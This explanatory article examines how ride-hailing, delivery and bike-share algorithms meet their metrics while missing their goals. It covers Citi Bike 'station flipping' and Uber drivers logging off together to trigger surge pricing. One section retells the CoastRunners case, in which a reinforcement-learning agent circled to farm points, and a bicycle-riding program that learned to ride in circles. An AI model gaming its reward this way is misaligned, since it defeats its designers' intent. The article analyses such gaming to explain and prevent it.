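# How Dispatch, Pricing and Matching Algorithms in Real Marketplaces Meet Their Metrics and Miss Their Goals

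## What marketplace algorithms optimise, and what it means to exploit an objective

Ride-hailing, food-delivery, bike-share and online labour companies run two-sided marketplaces, platforms that bring together two groups, such as riders and drivers, who value each other's presence. Algorithms do much of the managing on these platforms, including setting prices, ranking people and dispatch, which means choosing which worker to offer each job.

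An algorithm's objective is the quantity its designers built it to raise or lower. Its intended goal is what the designers said they wanted the objective to bring about. Goals such as reliable transport or a decent income for drivers are hard to measure, so companies use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, a short wait for the car stands in for good service, and a high number of completed trips stands in for a market where riders and drivers find each other easily. A proxy can improve while the goal suffers, and there are many documented examples of this on platforms for rides, deliveries and shared bicycles.

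### One ride, from forecast to rating

Ride-hailing platforms forecast demand before riders open the app. *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting system of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that also operates abroad. The system uses the past week's half-hourly figures for ride requests and the hours drivers spend in service, together with rainfall, holidays and events such as concerts and national examinations, to predict both quantities for the next 48 half-hours. Its objective is to keep the forecasting error small. For requests to DiDi's regular service in June 2025, the weighted average error was about 11 percent, against 29 percent for reusing the previous week's figures. DiDi uses the forecasts in pricing and in deciding where to spend subsidies.

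Marketplaces also use algorithms to allocate subsidies. At Uber, a model predicts how riders and drivers in each city will respond to the coming week's bonuses and promotions, and an optimiser then divides a fixed budget among cities and programmes. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally but describes the quantity to maximise only as "some objective of importance to the business". *D³-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about DiDi's driver subsidies. Its controller targets completed rides and transaction value, under a strict cap on the subsidy rate.

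A taxi meter charges for the time and distance a trip actually took, but a ride-hailing app commits to a price when the rider enters a destination, when it can only estimate the travel time. Elmasri, Li and Wei (2026), in *Pricing rides as option contracts*, therefore treat the upfront price as an expected fare plus an insurance premium against a slow journey, and they put the premium at typically under 5 percent of the fare. The price can also include surge pricing, an automatic rise in fares, and usually in driver pay, when requests outnumber available drivers nearby. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021) explain in *Driver Surge Pricing* that its objective is to balance supply and demand, with higher fares holding demand down to the number of cars available and higher pay drawing drivers to busy places and hours.

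If the rider accepts the price, the platform has to choose a driver. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the open requests and free drivers into a batch and solves one assignment problem for all of them, rather than simply sending each rider the nearest driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1, and Driver B is two minutes away. A minute later, Rider 2 requests a car from a spot five minutes from B and ten from A. If the platform has already sent B to Rider 1, the two pickups take twelve minutes of driving, whereas sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 takes eight.

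The assignment step gives every feasible pair of rider and driver a weight and picks the pairs with the greatest total weight, using each person at most once. Everything then depends on what the weights measure. Lyft could choose weights that minimise pickup time. In 2021 it switched to weights that estimate how much a trip adds to a driver's earnings over the following hours:

Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

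Here r is the immediate reward from the trip, p the probability of a cancellation, d the trip's duration and γ a discount factor. V(s) is what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on, and V(s′) is the same figure for the destination. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn 300 dollars and another earns 150, the value of starting there at that time is the average, 225 dollars. A cheap ride into a busy district can therefore rank above a more expensive one to a quiet suburb.

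Lyft's software continually updates these values by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that DiDi also combines a learned estimate of future value with assignment over a window of a few seconds. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* covers a related use of reinforcement learning in that company's matching.

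According to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), Lyft scores each possible match on predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and driver utilization, among other things. Utilization is the share of drivers' logged-in time, or of their miles, spent carrying passengers. The chosen driver has perhaps ten or twenty seconds to respond. If the driver declines or doesn't answer, the request goes back into the pool and the rider waits for another cycle. To shorten these delays, Lyft has been working on a system that notifies several drivers at once, which needs a rule for choosing between drivers who both accept. Lyft could reasonably give the ride to the first driver to accept or wait and pick the best-scoring one, and these may be different people. In the paper's simulations on Lyft data, the first rule produced the fastest and most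 numerous matches, while the second produced better ones.

Either side can still cancel after a request is accepted. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this stage in DiDi's markets outside China, where the company tracks the share of requests that drivers answer, the share that end in a completed trip, the average pickup time and gross merchandise volume. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) defines gross merchandise volume as the total value of transactions through the platform.

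These measures do not always improve in proportion to one another. A conventional dispatcher predicts answers and cancellations, turns the predictions into weights with a hand-written formula and then solves the matching problem. Liu and colleagues point out that improving any one of these stages may not improve the final assignment. In their two-week live test in three cities, replacing only the prediction stage cut average pickup time by 4.85 percent and raised the completion ratio by 1.93 percent. The full new system cut pickup time by only 1.84 percent but raised the completion ratio by 3.86 percent. A manager who judged the two versions by pickup time alone would have chosen the one with the lower completion ratio.

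At the end of a ride, the rider can give up to five stars. The score is one person's opinion, which a platform can use to compare drivers or to judge its own changes. Lyft, for instance, reports the share of completed rides that earn five stars, which leaves out riders who gave up waiting and took the bus.

### Objective, metric and goal

Lyft's 2021 change to its matching shows the difference between an objective, a metric and a goal, which people often confuse. The objective was drivers' long-term earnings. Azagirre and colleagues reported different metrics. Requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent, rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, the share of five-star rides rose by 1 percent, and the company estimated more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. The goal, in their account of Lyft's founding, was to improve people's lives through better transport, with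 less pollution, less traffic and less money spent on getting around.

This record contains no evidence that the change did harm, and a 13 percent fall in failed requests is probably close to something riders care about. But none of the four headline metrics measures traffic or pollution, which millions of additional rides a year could raise or lower, depending on how those riders would otherwise have travelled. The four metrics also leave out drivers' earnings, which were the objective.

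The objective was itself a proxy for drivers' income. Azagirre and colleagues describe the reward in one passage as the driver's dollar earnings and in another as the trip fare. Where a platform sets fares and driver pay separately, an algorithm that learns from fares optimises fares rather than drivers' income.

Some metrics also matter to people outside the company. Uber, which is publicly traded, gives investors quarterly guidance on net income and on gross bookings, a measure of the business done on the platform. Chen and colleagues at Uber explain that internal teams must predict how their products will affect these figures. Teams designing a product are likely to give more weight to a number that executives have promised to the public than to a goal that nobody measures.

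### Meeting the target and missing the goal

Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. When a trained AI system does it, researchers also call it reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the agent with the game's own score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Although its boat caught fire and crashed into others, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

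The agent was following the only instruction it had, which was to maximise the score. Dharna and colleagues note that the reward function looked harmless on its own and became exploitable only in combination with the lagoon and the reappearing targets. On a slightly different course, the boat might have raced properly. Anyone judging a pay rule or a dispatch rule likewise has to look at the streets, the phones and the people around it.

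Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, generalises the point. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law works better as a warning than as a literal claim, since Lyft and DiDi both report changes that improved several measures together. Pressure to improve a proxy rewards finding ways to do so without advancing the goal, and stronger pressure makes them more worth looking for.

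A feedback loop can make an algorithm miss its goal even when nobody is searching for a way to exploit its objective. In such a loop, the algorithm's decisions change the data on which its next decisions rest. The new DiDi dispatcher has one built in. Liu and colleagues train it to reproduce pairs of riders and drivers who completed a trip, and a pair can complete a trip only if a dispatcher offered it. Pairs that no dispatcher offered are among the alternatives that the model is trained to score lower, though some of them might have worked well. The researchers argue that the model can still pick out promising pairs that were never offered because they resemble completed ones, and the gains in the live test support this argument. But the test lasted two weeks, which is too short to tell whether the loop narrows the dispatcher's choices over a year or two. Price data has a similar gap. Elmasri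 and colleagues note that a paid price is recorded only if the rider went on to request the trip, so the price itself helps determine which data analysts have for studying prices.

Proxy drift is a slower process in which the link between a proxy and its goal weakens while the proxy stays in use. For example, if riders came to give five stars out of politeness, the average rating would become a weaker measure of driving quality each year, and no single decision would mark the point when it stopped being useful.

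Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each participant does best by behaving as the designer intends, and so gains nothing by gaming it. Garg and Nazerzadeh define a driver payment rule as incentive compatible if a driver who knows the rule, the patterns of demand and the length of each trip offered earns the most over the long run by accepting every request. Such a rule could still serve a badly chosen objective, because incentive compatibility concerns only participants' incentives.

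### What a case has to show

An unpopular algorithm is not necessarily an exploited one. A claim that a marketplace algorithm met its target and missed its goal has to answer four questions:

- What did the platform, or the regulator, measure?
- Did the system actually meet that measure?
- Which stated goal suffered?
- How strong is the evidence that meeting the measure caused the damage?

CoastRunners is a clear case of an exploited objective. The agent was measured by its score and beat human players on it, but the researchers said they had expected it to finish the race. They could also have retrained it on a different reward to see what changed. Marketplaces are harder to judge because companies state their goals vaguely or state several that conflict, so an outsider may be tempted to supply a goal and then fault the algorithm for missing it.

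Causes are also difficult to establish in a market, because a change for some people affects others. If Lyft had given half its riders the new matching algorithm, the drivers it moved around the city would also have served the other half. Experimenters call this effect of a treatment on the comparison group interference. Lyft instead switched the algorithm on and off for whole regions at a time, and found that most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch. Few outsiders can run a test like that. They have to rely on before-and-after comparisons, theoretical models or what drivers tell each other, all of which support weaker claims. For example, researchers can use a model to prove that a driver would profit from refusing certain trips, but they need other evidence to show that drivers actually refuse them.

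Each case should also identify who or what exploited the objective, because the repair depends on it. Participants may have worked out a rule and used it to their advantage. The algorithm may have found a way to score highly that its designers did not foresee, as the boat did. Or the company may have satisfied a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. A company can, for instance, use lockouts, in which it refuses to let licensed drivers log in or stay logged in, to limit the number of available drivers. A better pay formula may stop drivers from gaming the old one, but it will not stop a company from locking them out.

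Participants often work out a platform's rules without being told them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews studies in which Uber drivers inferred hidden rules from clues and tests, and others on drivers who log off together to trigger surge prices. A European Union directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law.

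Drivers who understand a platform's rules will not necessarily exploit them. Wang and Fielbaum simulated Manhattan with 500 drivers, each a language model instructed to maximise its own net income. When these drivers could read the rules, they declined 25 percent of offers to reposition, down from about 80 percent. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7 percent of its profit under a dispatch policy that reacts to lost requests, and nothing under one that plans ahead from a forecast. Human drivers may well respond differently.

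Platforms hold most of the data that would settle such questions, so the public record is partial. Liu and colleagues do not name the DiDi cities in their test, and they give percentage changes without the underlying levels. Lyft's revenue figure comes from the company's own estimation models, and the simulations by Ekbatani and colleagues use proprietary data that other researchers cannot check. Most of the engineering papers cited here have authors who work or have worked for the platform in question, and they describe systems that succeeded. An engineer who found that a dispatch rule met its metric but made the service worse would have less reason to publish and might not be allowed to. Evidence of failure therefore tends to come from people outside the company, who usually see only some of the trips and rarely know what the algorithm optimises.

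## Citi Bike riders who created shortages to be paid for fixing them

Members of Citi Bike, New York's bike-share system, can take a bike from any docking station that has one and return it to any station with an empty dock. On weekday mornings, commuters empty the stations in residential areas and fill those near offices, and in the evening they do the reverse. Lyft, which operates the system, sends out vans to move bikes back. It also runs Bike Angels, which rewards members for riding bikes from full stations to empty ones. Lyft is the only buyer of this work, and an algorithm sets the reward.

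### The research behind the points

Researchers at Cornell University designed the scheme with Motivate, the company that ran Citi Bike before Lyft took over in 2018. Freund and colleagues explain in *Analytics and Bikes* (2019) that Motivate could not charge more for rides that worsened the imbalance, because its agreements with cities required it to sell annual plans with unlimited rides. In 2015 the researchers suggested paying for rides that reduced it instead.

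A ride earns points if it lowers the estimated number of people who will find no bike to rent, or no dock to return one to, over the coming hours. Each station's estimate depends on how many bikes are there now and on a forecast of arrivals and departures. One more bike can raise or lower a station's estimate by at most one person.

In the first trial, Motivate labeled in advance which stations would earn points during each rush hour, and a fair number of points went to rides that didn't help or made things worse. The researchers then used the trial's data to work out how often the labels needed updating. Updating every 15 minutes was enough to reward exactly the right rides, and hourly updates kept more than 97.5 percent of the benefit. Motivate chose 15 minutes. But the data came from people riding under fixed labels, so the researchers could measure only how fast ordinary demand makes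 a label out of date, not how riders would behave once their rides could change the labels.

*Design and Management of Vehicle Sharing Systems* (2015) describes an earlier incentive scheme, tested for 30 days in a European city, whose designers assumed that riders might lie about their location or how much a detour inconvenienced them. Riders who exploit Bike Angels don't have to lie, because they really do move the bikes.

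Freund and colleagues, who designed the scheme, report that it improved service in New York as much as the vans did. They estimate that achieving the same effect with vehicles would have cost over $1 million a year and added 500 tons of emissions. MIT Sloan's *Innovating for a smoother ride* (2019) gives a lower figure from Motivate, roughly 30 percent of all rebalancing. The two figures may measure different things, such as service quality and bikes moved. Both come from people with a stake in the scheme, but even 30 percent is a large contribution from riders.

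### How to earn $4.80 for riding one block

The *New York Times* reporter Christopher Maag (2024), in *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*, set out the reward as it stood that summer. Taking a bike from a completely full station earned up to 4 points, and docking at an empty one earned up to 4 more. A member who had moved at least four bikes within 24 hours got three times the points. Lyft paid 20 cents a point, so the most a single ride could earn was

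(4 + 4) × 3 × $0.20 = $4.80

The formula doesn't include distance, so riders earn the most per hour when a full station is right beside an empty one. That seldom happens by itself, since neighbouring stations tend to fill and empty together.

At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in August 2024, Maag watched seven riders begin to create a shortage at the Citi Bike station on Broadway and 53rd Street. Each rode a bike one block east to Seventh Avenue, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the one on Seventh Avenue was full. At 10:15 Lyft's software recalculated the points and offered the maximum for every bike ridden back to Broadway. The riders then started riding the bikes back west.

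The riders also benefited from a rule that fixes the points for both ends of a ride when the rider unlocks the bike. A Lyft employee described the rule on the company's forum in reply to *App map says ride is positive. But docking terminates streak* (2024), DemonAngel's complaint about losing the multiplier. Between two resets, the tenth bike returned to Broadway could therefore earn as much as the first, even though the station was no longer empty.

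Earning the headline figure of $6,000 a month takes 1,250 rides at the top rate, or about 42 a day. At five minutes a ride, that is 104 hours of riding and running. If the crew keeps going after the first return trip, the next reset can make the eastward ride pay as well. Half of the 1,250 rides could then go east and half west, and Lyft would have paid $6,000 for every bike to end up where it began.

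Few people earned anything like that. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told FOX 5 NY in *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* that he made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer, and that some others made $7,000 or $8,000. A Lyft spokesman told Maag that fewer than ten of the tens of thousands of Bike Angels had flipped stations, as the practice is called.

The evidence that flipping happened is unusually good, since a reporter stood on the corner and the riders explained what they were doing. There is much less evidence that it harmed other riders, mostly complaints on Reddit that flipping might leave people without a bike or a dock. Anyone who had that problem at Broadway could usually have walked a block to Seventh Avenue, so flipping probably hurt Lyft most.

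### Why the loop pays

Lyft pays riders for moves that relieve an imbalance but doesn't charge them for moves that create one. According to Citi Bike's *Bike Angels Rewards Program*, a trip that starts at a station in need of bikes, or ends at one in need of docks, earns no points. A crew can therefore create a shortage without penalty and then get paid to fix it.

Lyft imposes one penalty: a harmful ride ends the threefold multiplier, according to its *Guide to streaks*, while a neutral ride doesn't affect it. Flippers can avoid this penalty by draining a station that starts out neutral, because the points stay fixed between resets and every one of those rides still counts as neutral.

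Lyft had already tried to prevent local shuffling. In *Definition of a positive ride?*, the user mg09383 asked why a ride from a station offering 8 points for a removal to one offering 2 for a removal earned nothing, when it seemed to be an improvement of 6. A member of the Bike Angels team answered that otherwise people would make lots of moves within a neighbourhood without relieving it. The rule stops riders from passing bikes between two crowded stations, but it doesn't stop a crew that empties one of them first.

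### A reward that sums to zero

A different payment rule would make the loop worthless. Suppose two neighbouring stations each have 20 docks and 10 bikes, and 4 riders are expected to be disappointed over the next few hours. Moving one bike from the first station to the second raises that number by 0.1, the second bike by 0.3, the third by 0.5, and so on up to 1.9 for the tenth, because each move does more harm as the shortage deepens. When the first station is empty and the second is full, the expected number of disappointed riders is 14.

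Now suppose Lyft pays one credit for each disappointed rider a move prevents, and charges one credit for each it causes. The crew pays 10 credits on the way out and earns 10 on the way back. Longer routes give the same result. If Φ(s) is the score of the whole system in state s (here, minus the expected number of disappointed riders), each move earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the new score less the old. Over a loop through three states, the crew earns

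[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. No closed loop can make a profit, however clever the route.

This kind of reward comes from reinforcement learning, where designers often give a program extra rewards for making progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for heading towards a goal, with no penalty for heading away. It learned to ride in circles, much like the boat in CoastRunners. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with a method known as potential-based reward shaping. If the extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is what they call a potential function, adding it does not change which behaviour is best. They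 also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the best behaviour in some environment.

Their theorem covers a single learner with another task to do, whereas points are a flipper's only income and a crew has several members. The crew's combined points still sum to zero over a loop, as long as Lyft charges everyone who moves a bike.

The rule would still allow credits for useful round trips. Someone who rides a bike to the Upper West Side before the morning rush and back to Midtown before the evening rush has helped twice. The bike ends where it started, but demand changes between the rides, which changes the score, so both rides can earn credits.

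Bike Angels departs from this rule in three ways, and any one of them is enough to make the loop profitable. Using the same two stations, the crew's credits under each variant would be:

| Payment rule | Ten bikes out | Ten bikes back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change in score, updated after every move | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Improvements paid, damage free | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Both counted, but prices fixed until the next reset | −1 | +19 | +18 |
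| Both counted, but improvements tripled | −10 | +30 | +20 |

In the third row, the crew pays the price of the first, nearly harmless move for every bike it removes, and earns the price of the most urgent move for every bike it returns. So charging for harmful rides would not be enough. Lyft would also have to update the price after each move and either drop the multiplier or apply it equally to losses.

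### What charging for harmful rides would cost

If Lyft charged only Bike Angels for rides that worsen shortages, a crew could drain a station using accounts that had never joined the scheme. To prevent that, Lyft would have to charge every rider, including the commuter who takes the last bike from a residential station at 8 a.m. and docks it in Midtown. Citi Bike exists to serve such commuters, and annual members have paid for unlimited rides.

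Charging only the Angels would avoid that problem but drive some of them away. A member might make two commutes a day that each do 3 points' worth of harm, plus a detour worth 4 points. Today this member earns 4 points a day. Under symmetric charges, the member would lose 2 points a day and would do better to leave the scheme, and Lyft would lose the detour.

It is hard to say how many people would leave, because the evidence is anecdotal. BananaBlack, in *Why would I ever move an e-bike?*, wrote that the fee for riding electric bikes made it hard to justify moving them, so the bikes piled up at certain stations. Riders also respond to the one penalty Lyft already has, which is losing the multiplier. DemonAngel once walked about a mile and a half to avoid it. A scheme that depends on goodwill and spare time probably can't impose many such fees or penalties.

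### Lyft's warnings and the riders' defence

Lyft didn't change the formula at first. In late August 2024 it emailed suspected flippers, warning that further station flipping could get them removed from the scheme. A few days later, Maag saw six of the former flippers making longer trips from Broadway instead. Station flipping resumed a few weeks later. One Wednesday morning in September, the Broadway station had 77 bikes at 10 a.m. and 22 fewer by 10:04. Another 31 had appeared on Seventh Avenue, and docks at both stations filled and emptied for the next three hours.

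In November Lyft published new *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024). The terms bar members from moving bikes between stations in a way that raises the points on offer, and from chaining rides together to earn more than a single ride with the same net effect would have earned. The second clause is close to the zero-sum rule, but as a contract term rather than a formula. Lyft can withhold points, remove members from the scheme or close their accounts. Read literally, the first clause covers many ordinary commutes, so enforcement depends heavily on Lyft's judgement about who is gaming the scheme.

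The security writer Bruce Schneier also favoured catching and banning people. Readers of his *Hacking the “Bike Angels” System for Moving Bikeshares* (2024) preferred to change the algorithm. One suggested resetting the points at random times, which would make a crew's work less predictable but still profitable, since an emptied station may well stay empty until the next reset. Another suggested paying less for bringing bikes to an empty station when a full one is nearby. That would have cut earnings from the Broadway loop with little harm to other riders, and pushed flippers towards longer, less lucrative routes.

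It is unclear how much of the formula has changed. Now I Know's *The Loophole That Gets You Paid for Riding a Bike* reports that Lyft halved the reward, to $10 for 100 points. But in December 2025, Citi Bike's *Rewards* page offered gift cards from $10 for 100 points up to $200 for 1,000, so riders who saved up 1,000 points still got the old rate of 20 cents a point. Bike Angels was still running in April 2026, when Citi Bike's monthly report listed it among the ways the company redistributes bikes. *Mamdani Won't Guarantee More Citi Bike Service* (Duggan, 2026) reports that full and empty stations were still a common complaint in November 2026, but commuting alone would produce many such stations.

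The flippers argued that they had followed Lyft's rules as written. "If Lyft wants something else, they can change the algorithm," one told Maag. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher who studies the ethics of algorithms, took their side for a different reason. Bike Angels do essential work for Lyft without the holidays or health insurance its employees get, and Mittelstadt was pleased to see a few of them win back some control. This is a fair reason to pay more for useful rides, but it doesn't make the one-block rides useful. Epperson admitted that flipping was "not really in the spirit of the program."

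Lyft had not always made that spirit clear. The company's *Bike Angels* page for the San Francisco area had a section headed "Loop the loop", in which it advised members to look for trips that lead back to their starting point and "create circuits that keep earning points."

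## Uber drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing

Ride-hailing drivers can make cars appear scarce just by switching off an app, whereas the Bike Angels crews had to move bikes to create a shortage.

An Uber fare has two parts. The first is like a taxi fare, with fixed fees plus a charge for each minute and mile, and the second is a surge fee. Uber keeps the exact surge formula secret, but any formula that compares requests with available drivers must estimate how many drivers are available, and the obvious estimate is the number logged in to the app.

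The number of available drivers is a proxy for how many drivers are nearby and free to work. It falls when drivers are busy with passengers or have gone home, and a higher fare then does some good because it leads some riders to wait and some drivers to come. It also falls when a hundred drivers in a car park switch off their apps, and riders then pay extra to attract drivers who are already there.

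### The car park at Reagan National

The best-known case comes from WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report of May 2019. Between 120 and 150 drivers would wait in the ride-hailing lot at this Washington airport for the evening rush, sometimes for hours. Several times a night they turned off their apps together for a minute or two until the fare rose, then turned them back on and took rides at the higher fare. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes one driver who said they knew when the planes landed and logged off five minutes beforehand, and that the surge came to $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

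The drivers said Uber kept 35 to 40 percent of the fare and they could no longer cover their expenses. Lyft answered that most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour, and warned that such behaviour could get drivers removed from the platform. Uber said the practice was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Uber is best placed to know how common the practice is, because it can see which drivers log off and when, but its statement gave no figures.

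Others disagreed with Uber. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* cited drivers, including the host of a YouTube channel for drivers, who said the practice was happening across the country. Tripathy's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, reports that researchers at DiDi had described the same behaviour among that company's drivers. This account is second-hand, but it comes from inside a platform, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

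Drivers were already familiar with the idea in 2017. University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* summarises a study by Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson of Warwick and Lior Zalmanson of New York University. They interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

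Posts like these show that drivers encouraged each other to log off, but not how many logged off or whether the fare changed. Zalmanson later described the finding to Youn more cautiously than the university's headline had, as "some incidents" in which drivers tried to coordinate.

### A game for two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a simple game to work out when logging off pays. Two drivers compete for an average of D customers, where D lies between 1 and 2, and each driver can serve one customer. If S is the number of drivers with the app on, the fare is

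base fare, when S ≥ D

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D, when S < D

Drivers who log off can still earn something if they log back on after the fare rises and get a customer before the algorithm lowers it again. But a driver who stayed logged on gets the first customer.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and demand averages 1.5 customers. If both drivers stay on, there is no surge, and each has a three-in-four chance of a $10 ride, so each expects $7.50. If both log off, the fare rises to $20 and their chances stay the same, so each expects $15. If only one logs off, the fare rises to $13.33, and the driver who stayed on is sure of a ride at that fare. That leaves an average of half a customer for the other driver, who expects $6.67.

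| Demand and choice | Other driver stays on | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1.5, stay on | $7.50 | $13.33 |
| D = 1.5, log off | $6.67 | $15.00 |
| D = 1.8, stay on | $9.00 | $14.44 |
| D = 1.8, log off | $11.56 | $18.00 |

At a demand of 1.5, each driver does best by copying the other. Staying on together and logging off together are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither driver can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must cooperate to catch a stag. The drivers earn twice as much if they log off together, but each has to trust the other to do it.

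At a demand of 1.8, a driver no longer has to trust the other to log off too. A driver who logs off alone still expects $11.56, more than the $9 from staying on, because there are nearly enough customers for both. With these fares, logging off alone becomes the better choice at a demand of about 1.58. Drivers are therefore most tempted to fake a shortage when the market is already close to having one.

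A smaller surge can stop drivers from cooperating. With a maximum surge of $5 and a demand of 1.2, two drivers who log off expect $9 each, against $6 if both stay on. But a driver who stays on while the other logs off earns $10.83. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each driver's best choice is to stay on, so both earn $6 instead of $9.

The researchers also simulated 160 drivers over a whole day and got short evening surges much like those at Reagan National. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because they assumed that drivers would follow the strategy that earned the group the most, while real drivers have to organise that cooperation. They also limited each driver's time offline to 20 minutes, which largely determined how long the surges could last.

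### Price records from 59 urban areas

Outsiders can't see how many Uber drivers are online, but in 2019 they could request fare estimates from Uber's software as often as they liked. Between 31 May and 25 June, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They requested a new estimate for each route every 2 to 30 seconds for three to seven days.

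The researchers first had to separate the surge from the rest of the fare. Uber's software supplied its rates per minute and per mile and the expected duration and distance of each trip, so they could calculate the ordinary fare and subtract it. The remainder still included fixed charges such as airport fees. They assumed that the surge had dropped to zero at least once on every route, so they took the smallest remainder on each route as the fixed charges and counted anything above it as surge.

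They then divided the surge by the ordinary fare, to compare a short ride in Chennai with a long one in Chicago, and measured how much this ratio changed each minute. They left out the minutes with no change and fitted two bell curves to the rest. The narrow curve captured rounding and the slow drift of fares with traffic, and the wide one captured sudden jumps. In the examples they give, a typical slow change was about 0.3 percent of the ordinary fare and a typical jump was about 5 percent. Where surges are large and frequent, the second curve is very wide and accounts for a large share of the changes.

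At Reagan National, fares surged for long stretches of the morning and evening rush hours, when traffic kept drivers busy longer on each trip. That is how surge pricing should work. But from about 7 p.m. on 4 June until 3 a.m., fares surged by around $10 every 30 to 40 minutes, for about 20 minutes each time.

To find out whether arriving passengers had caused these surges, Schröder and colleagues counted the seats on every plane that landed. The correlation between seats and surge was at most 0.31 that evening, where 1 would be a perfect match, and at most about 0.39 on other evenings. Fares for Uber Black, the company's premium service, hardly surged that day. Neither check is conclusive, since planes are not equally full and people who pay for Uber Black may travel at different times. But together they make it less likely that a burst of passengers caused each surge.

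The method found a similar pattern in six other places, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two parts of New York. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not directly imply" that drivers caused all the surges there, and that confirming it might require observing drivers directly. Later researchers have been less careful. For example, Wang and Fielbaum cite the study as documenting such shortages at 137 locations, but 137 is the number of routes it recorded.

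Regular surges could have other causes. One of the New York locations was Pennsylvania Station, where a train can deliver hundreds of people who all want a car at once. The pricing algorithm might also produce cycles by itself. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) mentions a model by Daniel Freund and Garrett van Ryzin in which switching between a high and a low price makes the supply of drivers rise and fall repeatedly, even though no driver is trying to manipulate anything.

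Drivers at Reagan National described what they did, and the price record there broadly fits their account, although the 20-minute surges are much longer than the minute or two that WJLA reported. For the other six places, the only evidence is the price record.

### Why a car park is easier to organise than a city

Sekani Wright, a Los Angeles driver, thought the Warwick study was nonsense. In *Your Private Driver*, Wright (2017) argued that drivers had talked about mass log-offs but never carried them out. Thousands of drivers were available in Los Angeles at any time, and Wright had seen at most a few dozen agree to log off together. More than half of Uber's drivers worked less than 15 hours a week and wouldn't want to spend that time parked.

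Wright also doubted that a coordinated log-off would earn drivers more even if it happened, because drivers outside the agreement would take the waiting riders, riders could wait until the surge ended, and the surge would disappear as soon as everyone logged back on.

Less than two years later, WJLA's report contradicted Wright's claim that no such action had ever taken place. Wright's objections still apply to a city, but the airport is an exception because drivers in the lot can see each other and, since they are already waiting for the same planes, lose little by going offline for a few minutes. Schröder and colleagues likewise expect frequent log-offs to be harder to organise on city routes, where drivers have no central place to meet.

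Coordinating a log-off can take some effort even at an airport. Yu and colleagues quote a 2016 forum post about Los Angeles International Airport, whose writer wanted someone to make a huge sign telling drivers to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level. Drivers would take turns holding the sign at the entrance.

Researchers disagree about Wright's last objection, that the surge disappears when the drivers return. In the two-driver game, returning drivers pick up their customers before the fare falls. In the model by Yu and colleagues, the fare falls gradually and drivers keep picking up riders as it falls. The drivers all log off when the fare drops below one threshold and return when it rises above a higher one.

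In one of their examples, the keenest rider would pay $50 on top of the driver's costs, and the best steady fare is $40. If drivers instead log off when the fare falls to $15 and return when it reaches $45, they spend half their time offline. They also sell most of their rides near the bottom of that range, because low fares attract the most riders, so the average ride sells for about $26. A few drivers get $45, but the group would have earned far more at a steady $40.

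No driver can escape this cycle alone, because one who logs on early, while the rest are still offline, has to serve riders from all over the area and spends too long driving to each of them. Yu and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently dense market, every stable cycle leaves drivers as a group worse off than the steady fare would. Riders who get a car may pay less on average, but nobody can get one while the drivers are offline.

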